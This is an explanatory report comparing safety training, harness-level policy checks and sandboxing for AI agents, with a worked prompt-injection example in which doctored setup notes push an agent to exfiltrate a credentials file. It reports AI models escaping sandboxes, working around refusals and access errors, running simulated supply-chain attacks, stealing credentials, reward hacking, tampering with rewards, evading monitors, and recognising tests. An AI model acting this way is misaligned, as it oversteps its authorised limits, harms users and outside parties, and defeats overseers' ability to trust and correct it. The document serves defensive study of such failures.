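# Safety training, runtime controls and sandboxing for AI agents: how the three layers compare and combine

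## The three places where an agent can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so some of the text it produces turns into actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. An agent that goes wrong may delete a database or send a company's passwords to a stranger, whereas a chatbot that goes wrong gives its user a bad answer. The people who build and run agents therefore limit them in three places. Safety training changes the model itself, including what it refuses, whose instructions it follows and when it stops. The runtime policy layer is a set of checks in the surrounding software that can allow, block, change or escalate an action before it runs. Infrastructure controls are limits that the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the network or the identity system imposes on every program, regardless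 of the model's output or the surrounding software's checks.

These safeguards work with different information and break in different ways, so one of them is rarely a straight substitute for another.

### The agent loop

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. The software that turns it into an agent is the harness, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes as the scaffolding around a model: the loop, the tools, the management of context and the guardrails. (Anthropic develops the Claude models.)

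*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, notes on the working folder and the permissions in force, and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the turn ends, which can take hundreds of calls.

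Two features of the loop matter for safety. First, the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of every file or web page that the tools return all end up in the same growing text, the context. The harness can label the parts, but *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) points out that models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data. Second, the model never touches the computer directly. Each action begins as a tool call, which the harness can refuse. Once the harness has started a program, though, the program runs on its own.

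### One request, traced through all three

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The model replies with a call to run the tests, the output shows that a setting is missing, and the model requests the project's setup notes. Most of the notes are ordinary, but an outsider has added a paragraph telling the reader to send the project's credentials file, which contains passwords and access keys, to an address outside the company. The harness appends the notes to the context as it would any other output. Placing instructions in content that an agent reads, in order to redirect the agent, is called prompt injection.

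Safety training applies first, when the model processes the notes. The model's context includes the user's request, the suspicious paragraph, and its own reasoning about what to do next, which is more information about purpose than any later check is likely to receive. A well-trained model will probably ignore the paragraph and mention it to the user. But the model can't verify from the text who wrote the paragraph or who owns the address, and if it gets this wrong, nothing else inside the model will stop it from acting on the paragraph.

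If the model follows the paragraph's instructions, it produces a tool call. The runtime policy layer can check that call and stop it before the harness runs it. The check receives the tool's name, its arguments, and any history the harness passes on. A fixed rule might block any command that names the credentials file. An action classifier, a separate model that judges whether a proposed tool call should run, might flag an upload as unrelated to a failing test. The harness could also ask the user to approve the call.

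How well this works depends on how much the call reveals. A request to run the project's setup script looks routine, and if the upload happens inside the script, it never appears as a tool call. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the general weakness of checks at the tool boundary, which miss whatever a tool does after it starts. Checks that look at one call at a time have another gap. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) observes that a policy may permit both reading a confidential file and sending email, even though the two in sequence amount to a leak. Catching that requires a trajectory monitor, which judges a whole sequence of actions.

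Infrastructure controls come last, when the running program tries to open the credentials file through the operating system and then connect to the outside address. A sandbox, an execution environment that restricts the files, processes and network a program can reach, may not contain the file, though sandboxes vary widely in strength. Egress rules, which limit the outside destinations a program can contact and the routes it can use, may block the connection. Both controls work the same way whether the attempt came from a tool call or from inside a script.

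The operating system has no record of a request's purpose. A test may have a legitimate reason to read the credentials file, and its request to open the file looks the same as a malicious one. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, call this the semantic gap: application-level tools record an agent's apparent intent, while system-level tools record its effects. They built a tool that joins the two records and tried it on a similar case, in which a project's documentation led an agent to hidden instructions and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. The tool condensed 521 low-level events into 37, and a second language model, given the joined record, concluded with high confidence that it showed an attack. The tool only observes and does not block actions. This was a single staged case with no error rate, but it shows that much of the missing context can be recovered.

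When a call is refused, the refusal goes back into the context as the call's result and the loop continues. The ActPlane paper notes that operating-system sandboxes typically return an error code without explaining which rule the agent broke or how to comply. The model then has to guess, and may try another route.

The same paper offers some evidence on how many of developers' rules can be checked at each place. Zheng and colleagues collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects supply to coding agents and found 1,361 statements that require, forbid or condition an action. A language-model pipeline labelled the statements, and people reviewed a sample of 100. About 17% of the rules concerned only reasoning, communication or style, which an operating system cannot check. Another 38% required inspection of file contents, and 29% could be checked from a single operation. The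 remaining 16% depended on the order of several operations or on where data had travelled. One rule in that last group is almost the same as the example above: data from a settings file that commonly holds passwords must not reach the network.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks of agents into three groups by their source. The first is user misuse, where the person in charge directs the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. The second is model misbehaviour, where the agent takes harmful actions that nobody requested. The third is outside attacks through the files, tools and network connections that the agent uses, including prompt injection and conventional attacks on the harness.

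The credentials file could leak in any of these ways. The doctored setup notes are an attack, but the user might also request the upload, mistakenly believing that the address belongs to the company. Or the model might send the file to an outside debugging service because that looked like a quick way to get the test to pass. Anthropic reports that Claude models have done similar things, such as escaping a sandbox to complete a task and searching a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It also says that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, including ways around unwritten restrictions.

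A safeguard that judges intentions depends on where an instruction comes from. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent, Claude Code, a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send a credentials file to an outside server. The agent sent the file in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that judge actions by the user's wishes had no basis for blocking it. All the runs used the same prompt, so the figure does not estimate how often such tricks succeed in general. Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment work in this situation. A fixed rule in the harness against reading that file would arguably have worked too, at least for calls that named the file openly, but Anthropic's scheme has no separate place for such rules.

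### Unlikely, and impossible under stated assumptions

Safety training makes the upload unlikely, while a sandbox that does not contain the credentials file makes it impossible, provided the sandbox works. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls these soft and hard enforcement. Soft mechanisms rely on a machine-learning model, so they are probabilistic and cannot guarantee success, whereas hard mechanisms are deterministic and often can.

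A low failure rate protects well against accidents but less well against an attacker who can keep trying. If a safeguard misses one attempt in a thousand, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, but Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7 show a similar rise, from roughly 0.1% success on single attempts to 5–6% after a hundred adaptive ones.

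Written instructions in the prompt are soft too, however stern the wording. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and gives the example of an agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) explains that such instructions are weak because the same model interprets the rule and chooses whether to follow it, so an attack on the model can defeat both steps at once.

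A control makes an action impossible only under certain conditions. In computer security, the standard conditions are Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor, a component that permits or rejects each action according to a policy. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to validate. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies these criteria to agents and finds that rules in the prompt fail all three. "Always invoked" means that every action passes through the check, a requirement called complete mediation. Products can openly fall short of it. For example, Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

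KAIROS, a system by Hempel and colleagues, runs an unmodified agent in a virtual machine and passes every file and network operation that crosses the boundary through a monitor. Nothing takes effect outside until the monitor releases it, even if the agent is fully hostile. They state that this guarantee holds only if the monitored channels are the sole connections to the outside, the company that serves the model does not collude with the attacker, and the host machine and monitor are correct. The guarantee does not cover escape from the virtual machine.

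*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that all provable defences rest on an assumption, such as the assumption in cryptography that factoring large numbers is hard, and says it is unclear what that assumption could be for AI agents. That doubt seems right for the model itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) avoids the problem by treating the model as untrusted and placing every assumption on the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold: the operating system, the isolation mechanism, the policy and the monitor.

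Even then, a rule that is guaranteed to hold may be the wrong rule. Hempel and colleagues tested a strict version of KAIROS that refused everything its written policy did not clearly allow. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under prompt injection, it completed 42.7% of legitimate tasks, against 82.7% for an agent with no defence. When a language model decided the unclear cases, the figure rose to 85.1%, with no measurable loss of security in their tests. The best version they found therefore uses a model's probabilistic judgement within limits enforced by deterministic rules.

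Operators who cannot predict which actions will be wrong can still reduce the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with its access. They do this mainly through least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. An agent that repairs a test seldom needs credentials for a live system, and if it doesn't have them, it matters less whether the model is fooled by the paragraph in the notes. Defence in depth means putting several safeguards between an error and its harm, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause damage. The safeguards must be separate, and Baracaldo warns that a better-trained model with a carefully written prompt is still a single layer.

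### Other ways to divide the field

There is no agreed way to classify these safeguards. Anthropic divides them by the component they protect: the environment in which the agent runs, the model, and the external content the agent can reach. Red Hat, the enterprise software company, proposed six layers in May 2026: a hardened platform, an isolated runtime, a sandboxed process with its own policy, guardrails on the conversation and its tool calls, red teaming (attacking one's own system to find faults), and deployment with identity and observability. Each layer is designed on the assumption that the one above it has been breached. Model training is not a separate layer, which makes sense because Red Hat sells the underlying platform.

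In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026), who is affiliated with a vendor of authorization checks, proposes the division closest to the three places used here. He separates alignment, authorization before each action, and sandboxed execution, then adds evaluation after the fact, which finds patterns in finished runs but cannot stop anything in progress. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) instead sorts controls by strength, placing best-effort analysis of tool calls in front of an enforcement barrier that applies however the agent arrived at the action. In *From Thinker to Society*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) classify threats by the agent's degree of autonomy, from reasoning alone to action and then to groups of agents. This classification is more useful for listing dangers than for deciding where to put a control.

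The same safeguard can therefore appear under quite different headings:

| Safeguard | Place among the three | Anthropic | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to resist injected instructions | Model | Model | No layer |
| Classifier that judges tool calls | Runtime policy layer | Model | Guardrails |
| Fixed limit on what a tool may do | Runtime policy layer | External content | Guardrails |
| Virtual machine around the agent | Infrastructure | Environment | Isolated runtime |
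| Egress rules | Infrastructure | Environment | Platform and process sandbox |

The classifier is the entry most likely to cause confusion. Anthropic groups classifiers with the model because both are probabilistic. Sorted by place, the classifier belongs to the runtime policy layer, because the harness holds the tool call until the classifier returns a verdict, and an operator can replace the classifier without retraining the agent's model. It is still a soft safeguard. *Ring-0 by Default* notes that a monitor which is itself a model is separate from the agent but still exposed to the data, since its input includes the text of the action it judges. A rule in the prompt counts with the model because, although the harness inserts it, it works only if the model complies.

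The line between harness and infrastructure is also a choice. LangChain, which makes a widely used agent framework, lists the sandbox and the file system as parts of the harness. Here, a limit counts as infrastructure if it would still hold after a fault in the harness. A network with no route to the outside address meets that test, but a permission rule inside the harness does not. A few systems fall into both categories. KAIROS enforces its decisions at the edge of a virtual machine and ActPlane does so in the operating system's kernel, but both rely partly on a language model to judge what the task requires.

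## Safety training inside the model

A language model first learns to predict text. This alone does not reliably teach it to refuse dangerous requests, rank one person's instructions above another's, or stop when something blocks its way. Developers instill these habits through further training, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model then keeps the habits in every harness and sandbox, including badly configured ones.

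### How developers train for safe conduct

Safety training usually starts with preference training. People, or sometimes another model, compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives any response a score r. In the standard formulation, the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), so equal scores mean an even chance and a two-point lead means about 88%. Developers then train the language model with reinforcement learning. It produces responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With agents, the reward model can score a whole run of tool calls. A run that fixes a failing test but deletes a folder the user didn't mention can score lower than one that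 stops to ask.

When a judge chooses between two responses, the model isn't given the reason, so it may learn the wrong lesson, such as that judges like long apologies. Principle-based training puts the reasons in writing. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own responses using written principles, and a model also makes many of the comparisons that people would otherwise make. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company taught the document to Astra, the model it released in September 2026. OpenAI trained the model on a large and varied set of examples of the principles being applied, with separate training on particular difficulties, such as using common sense in agentic settings. The hope is that the model will apply the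 judgement it learned to situations that no example covered.

Agents also need to know whose instructions to follow, so model developers rank the sources. The application developer's instructions come above the user's, and text in files, web pages and tool outputs has no authority of its own. They then train the model on examples where these sources conflict. In one, a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an order to do something else, and the model is rewarded for summarising the page. In another, the user tries to cancel a rule set by the application developer, and the model is rewarded for keeping to the rule. This training gives the model a strong habit of treating some text as data, but it does not create a separate channel for instructions.

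Fixed examples become outdated as attackers change their methods, so OpenAI also uses adversarial training. An automated attacker, GPT-Red, generates malicious instructions, and the model trains to resist them. The training must also reward legitimate work, because a model could resist every injection by ignoring everything it reads. The model could also learn to resist only one attacker's methods. OpenAI checks for this in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that a user writes to get past a model's refusals. Half of the prompts in its fixed test sets came from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

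Training an agent to stop is hard because much of its usefulness comes from keeping going. The same error message might indicate a bug to fix or a limit to respect. OpenAI reports that it trained Astra to take care over consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, which lists when the agent must pause for the user's approval, such as before a purchase. Astra's training also penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in other tasks.

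### Resistance to prompt injection

In OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red, Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. These are injections that arrive in outside content, such as the doctored setup notes. The failure rate fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480. Astra scored 99.99% on tests where a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, and OpenAI considers those tests saturated.

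An outside test by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to assess them, produced less favorable results. It used 1,810 curated attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. Gray Swan estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's safeguards were enabled, so the 8.5% doesn't measure training alone.

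The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 quoted earlier, which Anthropic gave in May 2026, come from a different Gray Swan benchmark, Agent Red Teaming. Anthropic offers them as evidence for its model-level defences as a group, which include training, classifiers and system prompts. Because the two benchmarks use different attacks and numbers of attempts, their results can't be used to rank Claude against Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it covers, but also that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

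If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In the earlier example of a safeguard that misses one attempt in a thousand, p is 0.1%, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 9.5%.

Little can be concluded from the gap between 9.5% and the 5–6% that Anthropic reports for Opus 4.7 after 100 adaptive attempts, because rounding alone could explain it. Anthropic's single-attempt figure of "roughly 0.1%" could stand for anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, for which the formula gives 4.9% to 13.9%. The attempts also aren't independent, which can make the true figure lower or higher than the formula's. If one scenario in twenty has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt and the others never fail, the average is still 0.1%, but only 4.3% of scenarios will have failed after 100 attempts, because the extra attempts on the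 safe ones achieve nothing. An adaptive attacker has the opposite effect by learning from unsuccessful attempts, which may make later ones more likely to succeed.

The formula still shows how a small failure rate adds up over repeated attempts. At OpenAI's 0.21% failure rate, a hundred independent attempts would succeed at least once about 19% of the time. An agent that reads a thousand web pages a day may give outsiders a thousand chances to plant something in its context. An operator who expects determined attackers should therefore look for a rate measured over many adaptive attempts, and treat a single-attempt rate as only a rough indication.

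### Staying within scope

Injection tests measure whether a model can ignore instructions from an outsider, while scope tests measure whether it stays within its limits when exceeding them would help it complete its task.

OpenAI built several such tests for Astra and ran them without the production safeguards that might have hidden the model's own behaviour. Some runs begin just after Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands in Codex, has rejected a command and told the agent not to try anything similar. Others begin with an access error or a warning from the environment. To test unstated limits, OpenAI used very hard hacking exercises and placed a vulnerable service nearby that was not part of the task. It also placed agents in realistic office applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, where every task could be completed safely.

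The last row below shows a further test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models.

| Conduct counted as a failure | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around Auto-review's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access error | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the planted service | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
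| Caused an unintended outcome in office software | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with the confirmation policy in the prompt | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Completed a simulated supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI's results are decent evidence that the training generalises. OpenAI built the Auto-review and warning tests after training Astra, and says it made no training environments to match the planted service. The confirmation policy helped Sol much more than Astra, which suggests that Astra had already learned most of what the policy requires. But the tests are narrow, and OpenAI cautions that the zeros don't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

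AISI's result on supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, shows why that caution is needed. AISI gave the models a difficult simulated security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool call, so the agents could reach no real system. AISI tested Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates in the table and adds that GPT-5.5 completed no such attacks. Astra never touched the planted service in OpenAI's test, but it went outside its scope far more often than its predecessor did in AISI's test.

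At least two things could explain the reversal. AISI counted completed attacks, so part of Astra's higher rate may reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, but asking protects people only if somebody is there to answer. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

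Clearer instructions made the behaviour much rarer. According to OpenAI, AISI saw it in 60 of 499 runs when the task description didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when it ruled access out more explicitly. The first figure is 12%, well below 29.2%, so the two percentages presumably count different things and can't be merged. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), written after Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests, recommends phrasing boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the agent has no access. If such a claim is false, the model has to work out which parts of its situation are real.

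Clear rules don't always prevent cheating. AISI also looked for cheating in security exercises with explicit rules and a defined route to the solution. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to get around the rules, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often described what they had done as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Training a model to respect limits won't help much if it doesn't recognise when it has reached one.

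Anthropic's recent models have improved quickly on a similar measure. Anthropic tested them inside a deliberately weakened sandbox in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%. Later that month Anthropic published Siren, an evaluation built around routine tasks, where the rates were lower. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) gives 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series. The rates fell steeply in both evaluations, but the scenarios were built to tempt the models,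 so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in everyday use.

In a test closer to ordinary work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, had each model produce the next turn, and used a monitor to label the results. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks, and Sol 73 times for conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one flagged case, the user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching out credentials.

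All of these measurements become harder to interpret as models get better at recognising tests. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting, and concluded that the low rates of misconduct it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Test recognition makes alarming results harder to interpret too. If Astra attacks only targets that it has correctly identified as simulated, AISI's 29.2% is much weaker evidence about what it would do on real networks. AISI couldn't rule this out, but OpenAI notes in its card that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had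 called real systems simulated before acting against them.

### How training can create the problem

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, which may not be what the developer wanted. Anthropic gives an old example from a boat-racing game, where a system earned points at checkpoints and learned to circle them endlessly, never finishing the race. This is usually called reward hacking.

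A coding agent's reward often comes from a program, such as a set of tests that its code must pass. If the agent can reach the answers or interfere with the tests, cheating earns as much reward as solving the problem, and each time it is rewarded, the agent becomes more likely to cheat. A task with no honest solution is worse because only cheating is rewarded. Anthropic says that training environments with these two defects contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour in its models.

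Rewards for good conduct can go wrong in the same way. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. The model had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for various faults. Some flawed environments had stayed in training too long because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

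To find out what happens without such checks, Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-sized model badly, using large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 real training environments. In each environment, a model had already cheated during a real training run or a quality review had found that cheating was possible. The researchers then placed the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, in simulations based partly on recent security incidents, with another language model simulating the tools.

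Hacker-Opus broke out of its simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked internal and outside systems to get an answer key. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one simulation the model attacked an outside company's infrastructure even after describing that infrastructure as real. The model also tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Its written reasoning showed a strong concern with satisfying the grader.

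Anthropic ran the same security simulations on several of its publicly available models and on the model as it was before training on the 80 environments. The original model never launched an unauthorised attack, and none of the public models misbehaved as much as the trained model. Comparing the trained model with the original can't by itself separate the effect of cheating from the effect of more reinforcement learning in general. The public models help separate the two because they had also been through a great deal of reinforcement learning, but in environments that Anthropic had checked more carefully.

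The experiment shows that rewarded cheating in training can lead to serious misconduct on other tasks, but not how much of the misconduct in real incidents such cheating caused. All 80 environments were open to cheating, a far higher share than in a normal training run. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a plausible risk factor in the recent incidents, and Anthropic says it doesn't believe that cheating in training is the only cause.

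Perhaps the most worrying finding is that Hacker-Opus appeared well aligned when a scenario had no obvious grader or offered no reward for misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research, and it could have passed ordinary behavioural tests. The researchers suggest examining models' internals as well as their behaviour, and recommend attacking training environments to find the flaws before a model does.

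### Conduct that no rule covers

Despite these problems, training does some things that the other layers do poorly or not at all. Nobody had told Astra to leave the planted service alone, and a harness can't enforce a rule that nobody has written. An access limit can do little about an agent that claims to have run tests when it hasn't. In coding tasks chosen to provoke such misleading statements, OpenAI found them four times as often in Sol's final messages as in Astra's. The rules on reasoning, communication and style that Zheng and colleagues found in developers' instruction files also depend mainly on the model's own habits.

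Training can also teach a model to consider the purpose of an action. Deleting a folder may be what the user wants or a disaster, and the model can use the conversation to judge which. This can reduce needless refusals as well as harm. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones.

However, the model's view of a request's purpose depends on what people tell it, which is why Anthropic's phishing exercise, described earlier, succeeded in 24 of 25 tries. The request to send the credentials file was one of several setup steps, and nothing in the conversation suggested that it came from anyone but the user, whose wishes the model had learned to serve. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would also have sent the file.

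That comparison is partly fair. A careful contractor might well have asked why a setup task needed to send passwords to a stranger, and better training could presumably make a model ask too. But some legitimate tasks do involve sending credentials to an outside service, and a model that objected to all of them would be a nuisance. Any judgement based on the conversation will fail if an attacker has made the conversation convincing enough.

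### What a deployer cannot fix

No amount of training so far has produced a model that always behaves as intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data or get past a tool's limits. Models can also still be misused deliberately. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the institute's testers needed several hours to find a general jailbreak, up from minutes one model generation earlier. That is a roughly 40-fold improvement, but the testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way. According to Exame, Anthropic's documentation for its managed agents states that the model's behaviour is not a security control.

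Trained habits are harder to maintain over long runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concerns an internal model built to work unaided for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over such runs. This especially affects rules that a user states once at the start, since hours of tool output may later fill the context. The model was also more persistent than earlier ones, which had stopped and returned to the user when they met a sandbox limit. It often kept looking for a workaround, and in one internal evaluation it found one after an hour.

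OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model specifically to remember instructions. It says this kept the model aligned through longer runs but gives no figures. OpenAI also replayed a small set of the earlier situations with all its new safeguards in place, including a trajectory monitor. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replay tested training and monitoring together, so it doesn't show how much the training contributed.

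OpenAI could make these repairs because it owned the model. A company that rents a model through an API usually can't change the weights. If it discovers that its agent follows a certain kind of injected instruction, it can rewrite the prompt, switch to another model, restrict what the agent can reach, or report the fault to the developer and wait for a new version.

The new version may also bring new weaknesses. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, it helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of any model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. A deployer that upgraded for the better injection resistance would also get the lower refusal rate, and would need to run its own tests to find out whether that matters for its users.

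## Written rules enforced by the agent harness

A company that can't retrain the model it rents can still decide which of the model's requests its harness carries out. The most direct way is to write the limits as rules and have ordinary code check every tool call against them. The code applies the same rules however the model arrived at the call, so persuading the model to make a forbidden call doesn't change the result of the check.

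### Intercepting a tool call

Just before running a tool, the harness passes the tool's name and arguments to a checking function, usually with the user's identity and the session history. The function can allow the call, deny it, modify it (for instance, by removing an attachment from an email), or refer it to a person. The harness acts on the decision and logs the call, the decision and the rule behind it.

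Baracaldo recommends splitting rule enforcement among three components, an arrangement taken from traditional access control. An enforcement point intercepts the agent's call, a decision point decides whether the call breaks a rule, and a separate store holds the rules. An administrator can then edit a rule without changing the agent's code.

In pseudocode, a rule for the earlier credentials-file example might look like this:

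```
check(tool, arguments, user, history):
    if tool is "read_file":
        file = real_location(arguments.path)
        if file is "/project/credentials":
            deny: "This file is off limits. Continue without it."
        if file is inside "/project":
            allow
    deny: "No rule permits this call."
```

Suppose the agent asks to read the setup notes at /project/docs/setup.txt. The file isn't the credentials file and is inside the project folder, so the harness reads it and logs the call as allowed. The doctored paragraph in the notes then leads the model to request /project/credentials. This request matches the first test, so the harness doesn't open the file, logs the refusal, and returns the message to the model as the result of the call. The order of the tests matters because the credentials file is also inside the project folder, so the second test alone would have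 allowed the request.

The harness has to follow links to find a file's real location before it compares paths because, as Anthropic warns, a link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it. This rule doesn't depend on the user or the agent's earlier actions. A stricter rule could, for example by requiring approval for any upload once the agent has read an outside web page.

### Lists and conditional rules

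The simplest policies are lists. A deny list blocks the actions its author thought of and permits everything else, while an allow list permits only the actions it names. The pseudocode combines the two: it blocks one file, permits one folder, and refuses any call that matches neither.

A list that names only tools is too coarse for many agents. An email assistant needs its sending tool to write to a colleague, but the same tool can send the whole inbox to a stranger. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested tool_filter, a defence in which a model picks the tools a task needs before the agent starts and the harness removes the rest. With tool_filter, agents completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded than with a system that also checked the arguments passed to each tool. The filter could make a task impossible by removing a necessary tool, and attackers could still choose the arguments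 for any tool that remained.

Policy languages let rules depend on such details. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and an action. For example, if a bank transfer is about to run (the trigger) and the recipient isn't a verified family member (the condition), the rule might request the user's approval (the action). A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action, or have the model reconsider its plan. AgentSpec connects to LangChain at three points: before an action, after its result comes back, and when the agent finishes.

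The conditions are small programs, so they can test anything a programmer can compute from the call and the history. In one test with a simulated household robot, a rule let the robot pour liquid only onto things on a list of what may get wet, such as houseplants. That rule alone prevented 96 of the 250 risky scenarios.

### Privileges for a single task

A fixed policy has to suit every task the agent might receive, so it usually permits more than any one task needs. Shi and colleagues built Progent, which writes a new policy for each task and revises it as the agent works.

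In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the policy has to expand to allow reading emails and posting messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that name. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, and the model tries to follow it. No rule permits sending email, so the harness blocks the call and returns an explanation, and the agent then posts the summary.

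A language model drafts the first policy from the user's request and proposes later changes. The changes are risky because the drafting model now reads the same emails with injected instructions as the agent. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, to compare the old and new policies, and injected instructions can't influence that comparison. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the harness accepts a new policy P′ automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one forbade. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval, so the set of permitted calls can't grow without it.

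This moves much of the remaining risk to whoever approves the expansions. An operator can deny them all, approve them all, set rules for particular tools, or have a person review each one. On the AgentDojo prompt-injection benchmark, only 6% of policy updates were expansions.

### Tracking where data came from

A rule may correctly allow the agent to send Alice a summary without limiting what the summary contains. To close this gap, the harness must track data as well as tool calls.

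CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts by splitting the agent into two models (described in Garby, Gordon and Sands, *The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026). A privileged model turns the user's request into a program of tool calls but never reads outside content directly. A quarantined model reads that content and returns values, such as a date or an address, but can't call tools. An instruction hidden in an email may corrupt one of those values, but it normally can't add a step to the program.

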